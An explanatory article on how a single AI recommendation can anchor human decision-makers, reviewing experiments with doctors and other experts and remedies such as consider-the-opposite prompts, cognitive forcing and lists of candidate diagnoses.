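# Offering several options or evidence instead of a single AI recommendation to reduce anchoring

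## How a single AI answer acts as an anchor

When a person decides a case with the help of an AI system, the system's answer can pull their judgment toward it even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, which happens when the first answer a person sees influences their later judgment more than its reliability warrants. Decision aids give a person information or advice on a case that the person then decides. Most show a single recommendation, such as a diagnosis, risk score or course of action, with or without an explanation. Researchers have proposed several other displays, such as lists of possible answers, or evidence for and against each possibility with no answer. But a good decision aid is usually right, so a display that weakens the influence of its wrong answers is of little use if people also stop following the right ones.

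Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath, sharp pain on one side of her chest, a slight fever and a cough. She flew home from abroad four days ago, and her left calf is a little swollen. Before meeting her, the doctor sees the decision aid's answer, pneumonia. Pneumonia fits the fever, cough and pain, so the doctor listens for crackles in the lungs, orders an X-ray and only glances at the calf. A doctor who started from the findings might have connected the flight with the swollen calf, put a clot in the lung near the top of the list, and treated the fever as a minor detail. Seeing the AI's answer first changes which findings the doctor notices and takes seriously.

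### Measuring the pull

When the judgment is a number, researchers commonly measure the influence of advice with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgment toward the advice, divided by the full distance between that judgment and the advice.

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

A pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist stayed at 40% and 1 if they adopted 60%. A final answer of 35% would give −0.25 because it moves away from the advice. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's.

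For choices between categories, two rates measure how people rely on AI answers. Overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person ends up agreeing with, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI answers that the person ends up disagreeing with. If the AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, a doctor who agrees with 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones has an overreliance of 60% and an under-reliance of 10%. The doctor might have given the same wrong answer in some of those 12 cases without the AI, and only a comparison with unaided judgments can exclude those cases.

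### Useful advice and anchors

Moving toward an adviser's estimate is often the right thing to do. Suppose a doctor's estimates typically miss the truth by 10 points and the AI's by 5, and their errors are independent. The combination with the smallest expected squared error then gives the AI's estimate a weight of 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8, so a doctor who moves only halfway toward it moves too little. If the AI typically misses by 20 points, the best weight is 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2, and moving halfway is far too much. Agreement with the AI therefore does not by itself show bias, because that also depends on how reliable the AI is and what the doctor had reason to believe about its reliability.

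The experiment that made anchoring famous used an anchor that carried no information. As the economist Jason Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974 spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the share of African countries among the members of the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the share was. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%. Any movement toward the wheel's number was an error, because nobody had a good reason to use it. An AI's answer can contain relevant information, so moving toward it is not necessarily an error.

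*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to apply the idea of anchoring to AI advice. It models a person choosing between two classes as multiplying three quantities, each raised to some power: the prior odds, the odds from the features of the case, and the odds from the AI's output. The power on the AI's output, β, is 1 for a rational person and greater than 1 under anchoring. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, its answer is worth odds of 4 to 1. If the prior odds are even and the features favour the other class by 6 to 1, a person with β = 1 overrules the AI, because 6 is greater than 4. At β = 1.5, the AI's answer counts for 4^1.5 = 8, and the person follows it.

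Since nobody can observe β, Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice rounds consistent with that figure. In the 36 test rounds, however, the AI was right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had flipped eight correct predictions. On the flipped predictions, the workers disagreed with the AI in 48% of rounds when they had 10 seconds and in 67% when they had 25 seconds. The team concluded that extra time lets people adjust further from the anchor, though the confidence interval for the trend only just excludes zero.

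A second experiment, with 479 participants, included a group without AI. In the cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, that group was right 61.8% of the time, compared with between 36% and 44% for the groups with AI help.

Collins objects that these data cannot distinguish insufficient adjustment from deference. The researchers observe only whether a worker disagreed with the AI. A worker who starts from the AI's answer and stops adjusting too soon produces the same record as one who follows the AI unless there is a clear reason not to, and extra seconds would help both. Deference was also reasonable given what the researchers had told people. In their own model, someone who believes the AI is 85% accurate treats its answer as odds of 5.7 to 1, whereas the true accuracy of 58.3% warrants only 1.4 to 1. An observer who knew only the true accuracy would estimate that person's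 β at about 5, which indicates severe anchoring, even though the person had reasoned correctly from a false premise.

Collins adds that the assisted groups did much better than the unaided group when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was nearly identical, at 61.9% for people alone and between 61% and 61.9% for the assisted groups. In most statistical tasks the AI is better than the person, and Collins argues that in those tasks people usually adjust too far from its answer. This is consistent with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to an essay that Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, roughly 75% of studies find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

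The objection is a good reason not to call the effect anchoring, but a patient with a missed clot is no better off if her doctor was deferring to the AI rather than anchoring on it. The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. Someone who adjusts too little from the AI's answer needs a reason to keep thinking, while someone who defers because of a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy needs better information about how often it is wrong.

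### How large the pull is

Researchers can measure the influence of an AI answer more directly by recording a person's own answer first and then counting only the changes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 dermatology questions alone and then saw a language model's answer with the textbook and guideline passages it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong switched to a correct AI answer in 64.3% of cases, and physicians who had been right kept their answer against a wrong AI in 64.6%. They did not defer blindly, but they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong.

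Physicians gave up a correct answer much more often when the AI's wrong answer looked well supported. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the cited passages supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so physicians may have found support in a passage because the answer had already persuaded them.

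*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct estimate of how much weight experts give to AI advice. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured the normalised weight of advice, which divides the size of a person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice, giving a value between 0 and 1. The mean was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. A regression on the final estimates showed a similar pattern. Without the countdown, the expert's own earlier estimate had a larger coefficient (0.57) than the AI's (0.41), while with the countdown the two were almost equal (0.50 and 0.48).

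The mean weight of 0.51 is weak evidence of bias by itself. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, according to earlier work that Rosbach and colleagues cite, but 50% is about right when the adviser is independent and as good as oneself. The AI also helped on average, reducing the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The mean weight may also be somewhat inflated, because no group made the second round of estimates without AI. Experts who look at an image again after two weeks will change some of their answers anyway, and the normalised measure counts every change as movement, including a change away from the advice.

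The AI's advice reduced the average error, but it led to more harmful reversals than helpful ones at the threshold that matters for treatment. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers checked which side of that line each estimate fell on. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate across the line. In 29, the AI's estimate turned a wrong judgment into a right one. Harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure (19 with the countdown and 19 without), but the final estimates in those cases were further off, by 27.8 points on average against 19.4. Experts still moved towards AI estimates that were worse than their own, but less strongly. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

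Larger effects appear when experimenters first build trust and then plant errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

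Training in AI use does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. One group received the original suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

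Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy on the top diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice the average loss. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, and the control group had good advice on the cases where the other group had bad advice, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the lack of good advice. The same caution applies to the mammogram figures.

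A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, kept the single recommendation and added information about how far to trust it. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers computed from three other language models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result fits the deference account, in which people follow wrong answers largely because they lack a cue that the answers may be wrong.

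### Remedies

Other remedies replace the single recommendation or add arguments against it. A candidate list shows several possible answers. In medicine this is often a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. For the woman in the emergency department, it would show a clot in the lung alongside pneumonia. A prediction set is a candidate list whose length follows a statistical rule, so that it contains the true answer at a chosen average rate. An evidence display shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, so it would at least list the woman's swollen calf. Two other remedies keep the AI's answer but add opposition to it. A consider-the-opposite prompt tells the decision-maker to think of reasons why the answer could be wrong. A devil's advocate is a person or AI assigned to argue against whatever answer the decision-maker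 currently favours.

All of these remedies change what people see or have to argue with. Others keep the recommendation the same but change when it appears, for instance by making people decide first. The best-known examples come from *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They call them cognitive forcing, their term for interventions that interrupt quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of decision. The term can also cover asking people to rule out an alternative, so it overlaps with consider-the-opposite prompts. In the 2021 experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion at once. Others had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

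When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately agreed with it in 64% of cases, and cognitive forcing reduced this to 48%. Forcing also raised the share of correct answers in those cases from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% that people achieved without AI. Across all cases, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without, which implies that participants in the forcing conditions lost roughly five points where the AI was right. They also found the system more complex. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a more recent randomised trial of diagnosis, in which Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Physicians did better in both orders than with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

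## Asking people to consider the opposite

Psychologists used consider-the-opposite prompts against anchoring and other biases long before AI systems gave advice. With such a prompt, a doctor who has seen an AI suggest pneumonia would have to give reasons against it before deciding, and might then think of the patient's flight and swollen calf, which could point to a blood clot instead. The prompt relies on what the person already knows. Candidate lists, evidence displays and devil's advocates borrow from this idea but supply the alternatives or objections.

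Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain why such a prompt should work. When people are asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they first test whether it costs exactly that, and search their memory for facts that fit, such as the high price of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate, so the estimate ends up close to the anchor. The researchers call this selective accessibility. People may well know facts that point to another answer, but those facts come to mind less easily. Asking for reasons against the anchor should bring them up.

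The theory also helps explain why warnings achieve so little. Mussweiler and colleagues describe experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which anchors kept their influence when people could win a prize for the best estimate, and even when the researchers had told them about the effect and its direction. Correcting for an anchor requires people to guess how far it has moved their estimate, which is hard for them to tell, whereas they can look for reasons the anchor might be wrong without making that guess.

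### Three instructions

The wording of a prompt matters because similar instructions can give people different tasks. Telling people to be fair and unbiased gives them a goal but no method. If they are told to consider the opposite, they have to look for reasons a particular answer could be wrong, whereas considering an alternative means working out how some other answer could be right. For the woman in the emergency department, the doctor might see "Keep an open mind", "What evidence is there against pneumonia?" or "What else could explain these findings?"

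An early version of the method, meant to reduce overconfidence, appears in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). People answered two-option general-knowledge questions, wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option, and rated how strong each reason was. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, listing arguments against the chosen answer made people less confident in it.

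In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this kind of prompt with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible, using two experiments with 150 participants. One was about people's tendency to judge new evidence on a social issue by whether it supports their existing view. The other was about their tendency to look for confirmation when testing an impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

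The comparison helps answer the objection that participants were only trying to please the experimenter. If they had been, an instruction to be unbiased should have worked at least as well, because it makes what the experimenter wants at least as clear. The comparison also suggests why general training may not protect people from wrong AI answers. A course like the one the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken teaches doctors to be careful, but it doesn't prompt them to look for evidence against the diagnosis in front of them.

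When a question has only two possible answers, considering an alternative is the same as considering the opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, separated the two tasks by using questions with several possible answers. They studied a different bias, explanation bias, in which people who explain how a hypothetical outcome could happen then find it more likely. Some participants explained one outcome, and others explained one and then a second.

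In the first experiment, 307 students judged how a taste for risk relates to success as a firefighter, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship. Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained only a negative relationship averaged 5.9, and those who explained only a positive one averaged 10.1. Every group that explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9. Explaining why there might be no relationship offset the first explanation as well as explaining the opposite relationship did.

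The third experiment tested which alternatives work. In the summer of 1993, 115 people who followed baseball read about the seven teams in a division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win it.

| What people explained before estimating | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos win | 68.6% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45.3% |
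| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51.4% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45.1% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64.5% |

Nearly everyone expected the Marlins, a new team, to finish last, and explaining how they could win did almost nothing to reduce the bias. Explaining a win by a plausible rival removed most or all of it and also led people to think of other possibilities. People who had explained a Cardinals or Cubs win did not rank those teams significantly higher than others did, but they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies at about 2.0 on average, compared with 3.2 among people who had explained only an Expos win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it, so the second explanation brought people closer to the right answer.

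The results of the second experiment fit poorly with the theory of selective accessibility. Of 548 students who read about two high-school football teams, some explained a narrow win for one team and then a convincing win for the same team, or the reverse. The facts they later recalled still favoured that team, yet their predictions were no more biased than those of students who had explained nothing. If judgments depended only on the facts that come to mind, the predictions should have stayed biased. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation makes the outcome seem less certain, and that people then start to imagine other possibilities.

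The two accounts lead to different prompts for doctors. If the main problem is a one-sided set of facts, the prompt should ask for findings that do not fit pneumonia. If the main problem is fixation on one answer, asking for any plausible second diagnosis may be enough, even if the doctor lists no findings against pneumonia.

### How much anchoring remains

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the prompt on experts who had all the information they needed. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces to be valued. Half heard that the experimenter thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and half heard 5,000. Each expert first said whether that figure was too high or too low. Before asking for an estimate, the experimenter told half of each group that a friend thought the figure was too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800),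 and asked, "What would you say argues against this price?"

Without that question, the average estimate was 3,563 marks after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. With it, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 marks, so a third of the anchoring effect remained. But each of the four groups had only 15 experts, and the reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 20 to 1,370 marks, so the question may have removed anywhere from almost none of the effect to all of it.

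The friend's opinion also complicates the result, because it gave experts a second view that pointed away from the anchor. An expert could have moved away from the anchor just by taking that view into account, without thinking of any counter-reasons. There is weak evidence that the reasons themselves mattered. Among experts who had heard the high figure, those who listed more arguments against it tended to give lower estimates (r = −0.39), though the correlation was not significant by the usual two-sided standard. Among those who had heard the low figure, there was no reliable relationship, perhaps because they listed only 1.3 arguments on average, compared with 2.7 in the high-figure group.

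A smaller gap between the groups does not necessarily mean better estimates. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. The prompt moved the low-anchor group's estimates closer to both values, but it moved the high-anchor group's estimates closer to 3,300 and further from 4,500.

In the second experiment, 31 students estimated two political probabilities, such as the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, after comparing each with 20% or 80%. The researchers told the students that these figures were random. Before estimating, some students listed three arguments for the outcome, some listed three against it, and some listed none. Arguments for the outcome raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. But the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor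 estimates did not shrink significantly.

The students who argued against their anchor overshot the average answer. Those who had seen 80% and argued that the outcome would not happen ended up 0.26 standard deviations below the average, while those who had seen 20% and argued that it would happen ended up 0.12 above it. Each group had only about ten people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that arguing against an anchor shifts an estimate in the other direction without removing the anchor's own influence, so the estimate is accurate only if the two effects happen to cancel out. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can distort a judgment that was accurate to begin with.

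They also describe a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which people estimated the chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election after comparing it with the last two digits of their social security number. Those who gave one reason against the anchor showed no significant anchoring, while those who gave a reason in line with it, or no reason, were significantly anchored.

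### When counter-reasons are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When debiasing backfires*, found that asking people for more counter-reasons can increase hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) reports that participants in the study read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. People who listed two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias. People who listed ten found it hard, and their hindsight bias increased.

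Asking people for many opposing reasons can backfire because they draw conclusions from how hard the task feels as well as from the reasons they find. A doctor asked for ten reasons against pneumonia might find three quickly, get stuck, decide that few others exist, and take this as a sign that the diagnosis was right.

That inference is somewhat reasonable. Good reasons against a correct diagnosis should be harder to find than good reasons against a wrong one, so difficulty can be a useful clue. It stops being useful when people are asked for ten reasons, because almost any answer then feels hard to argue against.

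These experiments call for caution because Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in Sanna's work. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reports that Sanna asked a journal to retract three papers from 2009 to 2011, apparently including one on how easily thoughts come to mind. Stanford's *Lawrence Sanna* lists news of an eighth retraction in January 2013 and another that September. The 2002 experiments predate the three papers, but the case for the backfire should rest on other researchers' data.

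*Belief Perseverance* describes two experiments on beliefs that people keep after learning that the report behind them was false. Participants who had listed many reasons for an alternative outcome later rated the reported outcome as more likely than did those who had listed few reasons or none. Conversely, people who had listed many reasons for the reported outcome found it less likely afterwards. The effort of finding the reasons explains this much more easily than their content does.

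Hirt and colleagues tested a related prediction with 228 students who knew basketball. Most explained how the Portland Trail Blazers could win their division. Some of these students then named either two or eight other contenders for a football championship or a best television comedy award before estimating Portland's chances. Naming alternatives reduced bias when it was easy to do, but the benefit carried over from television to basketball only for people with a low need for structure, meaning a weak preference for order and predictability.

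None of these experiments on the number of reasons involved anchors. The broader literature on hindsight bias still supports the method. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce the bias. It is sensible to ask for one or two counter-reasons, since one was enough in Chapman and Johnson's work.

### Prompts delivered by an AI

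An AI can ask people such questions in conversation. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tried this in August 2025. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through scenarios designed to bring out well-known biases. One group had no AI. A second could chat with an assistant based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. In both of these groups, the assistant could help fully, including by giving its best guess. A fourth group also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed its assistant to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

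In the anchoring task, people said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below an anchor of either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number. The question supplied the anchor and described it as random. The experiment therefore measured whether an AI can protect people from an anchor that came from elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether a prompt can protect them from the AI's own answer.

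Without AI, people who saw 50,000 gave a median estimate about 23,600 higher than people who saw 100. The optional chat reduced this gap by about 14,000. The compulsory chat with an assistant that answered freely reduced it to 2,000 or less. The estimated reduction with the reflective assistant was about 4,000 (standard error 4,700), so the data are compatible with no effect.

The freely answering assistant seems to have worked by supplying information. The true figure is about 9,900 births a day. Among people who had seen the low anchor, compulsory access to this assistant raised the median estimate by roughly 8,200, much closer to the truth. The reflective assistant lowered it by about 300. Questions can help people use what they know, but few people know how many babies are born in a day, and thinking harder does not provide the number. If the freely answering assistant had been wrong,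 people would presumably have been just as willing to adopt its figure.

The reflective assistant was also a loose test of considering the opposite. Its instructions suggested six approaches, including challenging assumptions and breaking the problem into parts. One sample question invited people to look at the matter from the opposite perspective, but the assistant did not have to ask it or request a reason why the anchor was wrong. A failure of this assistant is therefore weak evidence against the kind of specific question the car experts answered.

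People also dropped out at very different rates. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without AI, compared with 70% in the group with compulsory access to the freely answering assistant and 65% in the group with compulsory access to the reflective one. The median time rose from about six minutes to nearly ten. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, accounting for the uneven dropout could substantially shrink or even reverse some of the anchoring effects.

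The reflective assistant did not significantly reduce the other judgment biases either, though it did make people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma about a runaway train. A few minutes later, BIT took the assistants away and gave people two new scenarios. None of the groups differed significantly in how biased they were, so BIT found no sign that the reflective questions had left a lasting habit.

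*AI, Help Me Think* (2025) compares two assistants for choosing investment funds. One recommended funds, and the other gave feedback on reasoning that participants had first written out. Eleven participants preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the feedback. The recommendations tended to be better at bringing up funds that participants had not considered. Feedback on a person's own reasoning, like a request for counter-reasons, is limited because it starts from what the person already has in mind.

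### From random numbers to AI answers

Anything that weakens a random anchor is likely to help, but an AI's answer often deserves a lot of weight. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.5. Suppose a prompt cut this to a third, or about 0.17, which is the reduction that the car experiment found for anchors. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent, the typical error of the final estimate at weight w is

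typical error = √[(1 − w)² × (person's error)² + w² × (AI's error)²]

If a doctor typically misses by 10 points and the AI by 20, the prompt would lower the doctor's typical error when using the AI from 11.2 to 9.0 points, close to the lowest possible. If the AI typically misses by only 5 points, the same prompt would raise that error from 5.6 to 8.4 points, and the doctor would lose most of the benefit of using the AI.

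The same trade-off applies to choices between two options. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the doctor has an overreliance of 60% and an under-reliance of 10%. If a prompt lowers overreliance to 40%, the doctor gets four more cases right among the 20 where the AI is wrong. If it also raises under-reliance to 15%, the doctor loses four cases among the 80 where the AI is right, which cancels the gain. With more than two options, the prompt has to lower overreliance further to offset the same loss, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one.

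A prompt can avoid this trade-off only if people find stronger counter-reasons when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The dermatology experiment gives some hope that they can, since physicians who judged that the AI's citations did not support its wrong answer rarely gave up their own correct one. A question about particular evidence, such as "which findings does pneumonia not explain?", may therefore help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones better than a general request for objections, because doctors can object to almost any diagnosis, including a correct one.

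Diagnoses also differ from numbers in that they have no single opposite. A car dealer knows at once that the opposite of "too high" is "too low", but a doctor who suspects pneumonia has to come up with a specific alternative from a long list of other diseases. The baseball experiment suggests that any alternative will do as long as it is plausible. A doctor who thinks of a clot in the lung can ask whether it explains the swollen calf, but one who can think only of far-fetched alternatives may remain almost as sure of pneumonia as before.

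## Lists of possible diagnoses

The diseases in a differential diagnosis are competing explanations for the same findings. Normally only one of them is correct, whereas several treatments on a list may be acceptable. A patient can have pneumonia and a clot in the lung at once, but doctors usually have to settle on one main explanation.

For the woman with the swollen calf, an AI might put pneumonia at 50%, a clot in the lung at 30% and heart failure at 5%, leaving 15% for diseases not on the list. Many lists show only the order, so the doctor cannot tell how far ahead pneumonia is or how likely the list is to omit the true diagnosis. Prediction sets are meant to control the risk of such an omission.

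A list can supply a diagnosis the doctor had not thought of, which a consider-the-opposite prompt cannot do. It can also help a doctor who knows what a clot in the lung looks like but is leaning towards pneumonia, by showing that other diagnoses are plausible too.

A list can also fail. If it omits the true diagnosis, a doctor who chooses from it will be wrong. And if the doctor treats the top entry as the AI's answer and skims the rest, the list works like a single recommendation.

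These effects combine in a simple sum:

accuracy = T × a + L × b + M × c

Suppose the top entry is right in 65% of cases, the correct diagnosis is lower on the list in 15%, and it is missing from the list in 20%. A doctor who sees only the top entry might be right in 90% of the first group and 30% of the other two, for an overall accuracy of 69%. If seeing the full list doubles accuracy in the second group to 60%, overall accuracy rises to 73.5%. But the doctor may also reject a few correct top entries and become less likely to look beyond the list. If accuracy then drops to 85% in the first group and 20% in the third, overall accuracy is about 68%, slightly lower than with the top entry alone.

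### A trial of output formats with radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All of the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases (2,020 assessments in total) from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from options, and only a fully correct answer counted.

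One group of 24 had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Format | Radiologists | AI correct | Accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% CI) | Agreement with wrong AI answers | Agreement with correct AI answers |
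|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (top entry), 80% (any entry) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% | 91–94% |

Agreeing with the list means giving its top entry as the diagnosis. Agreement is given in ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported it separately for correct and incorrect explanations.

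The list did not clearly improve accuracy over having no AI, and accuracy was 9.7 points lower than with step-by-step reasoning (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 16.3). When the top entry was wrong, most radiologists gave it anyway, so overreliance was more than twice as high as with a diagnosis alone, though a list should reduce it. Underreliance was no better, at 12–25% compared with 10–19%.

Part of the gap in accuracy comes from GPT-4 itself, whose answers changed with the format requested. Its top entry was right in 13 of the 20 lists, and its step-by-step answer in 16 cases. The formats also failed on different cases, so the wrong top entries may have been more tempting than the wrong single answers. The researchers tried to correct for this with a regression that accounted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times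 as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list.

The list did best, however, in another check, which covered only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% for a diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right in all of them. The list seems to do no harm when its top entry is correct, so its poor overall result must come mostly from the other cases.

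In one example from the paper, GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses omitted the correct one, though its step-by-step answer identified it. A 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with masses in her liver and elsewhere. She had melanoma of the eye, which had spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis.

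Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering anything else. They cite research which found that people tend to overlook causes omitted from a fault tree, a branching diagram of possible causes. This could explain why radiologists miss a diagnosis that isn't on the list, but it does not explain why they so often chose the top entry over the other four. In three of the seven cases where the top entry was wrong, the correct diagnosis was directly below it.

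The comments in the melanoma example suggest another explanation. GPT-4 called metastatic carcinoma the best fit and gave a reason why each of the other four diagnoses was less likely. The radiologists saw a recommendation followed by arguments against the alternatives, which is almost the reverse of considering the opposite. If the other lists were similar, we can learn little from the trial about lists that present each disease evenhandedly.

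The last three entries also never contained the correct diagnosis, which was first or second in 16 cases and missing from the list in the other four. A two-entry list would have included it just as often, with less to read. The lists averaged 209 words, compared with 63 for a diagnosis alone.

### When the true diagnosis is missing

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 case histories that an AI system had compiled from patients' answers. Half the physicians also saw a list of the system's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the true diagnosis in exactly half of them. Physicians had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses.

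Physicians' overall accuracy was almost the same with the list of possible diagnoses (57.4%) as without it (56.3%). When the list included the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right in 84.1% of cases, compared with 72.7% for those who did not see it. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right in 30.7% of cases, compared with 38.6% for those who did not. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are consistent with a list helping when it includes the correct diagnosis and misleading when it does not.

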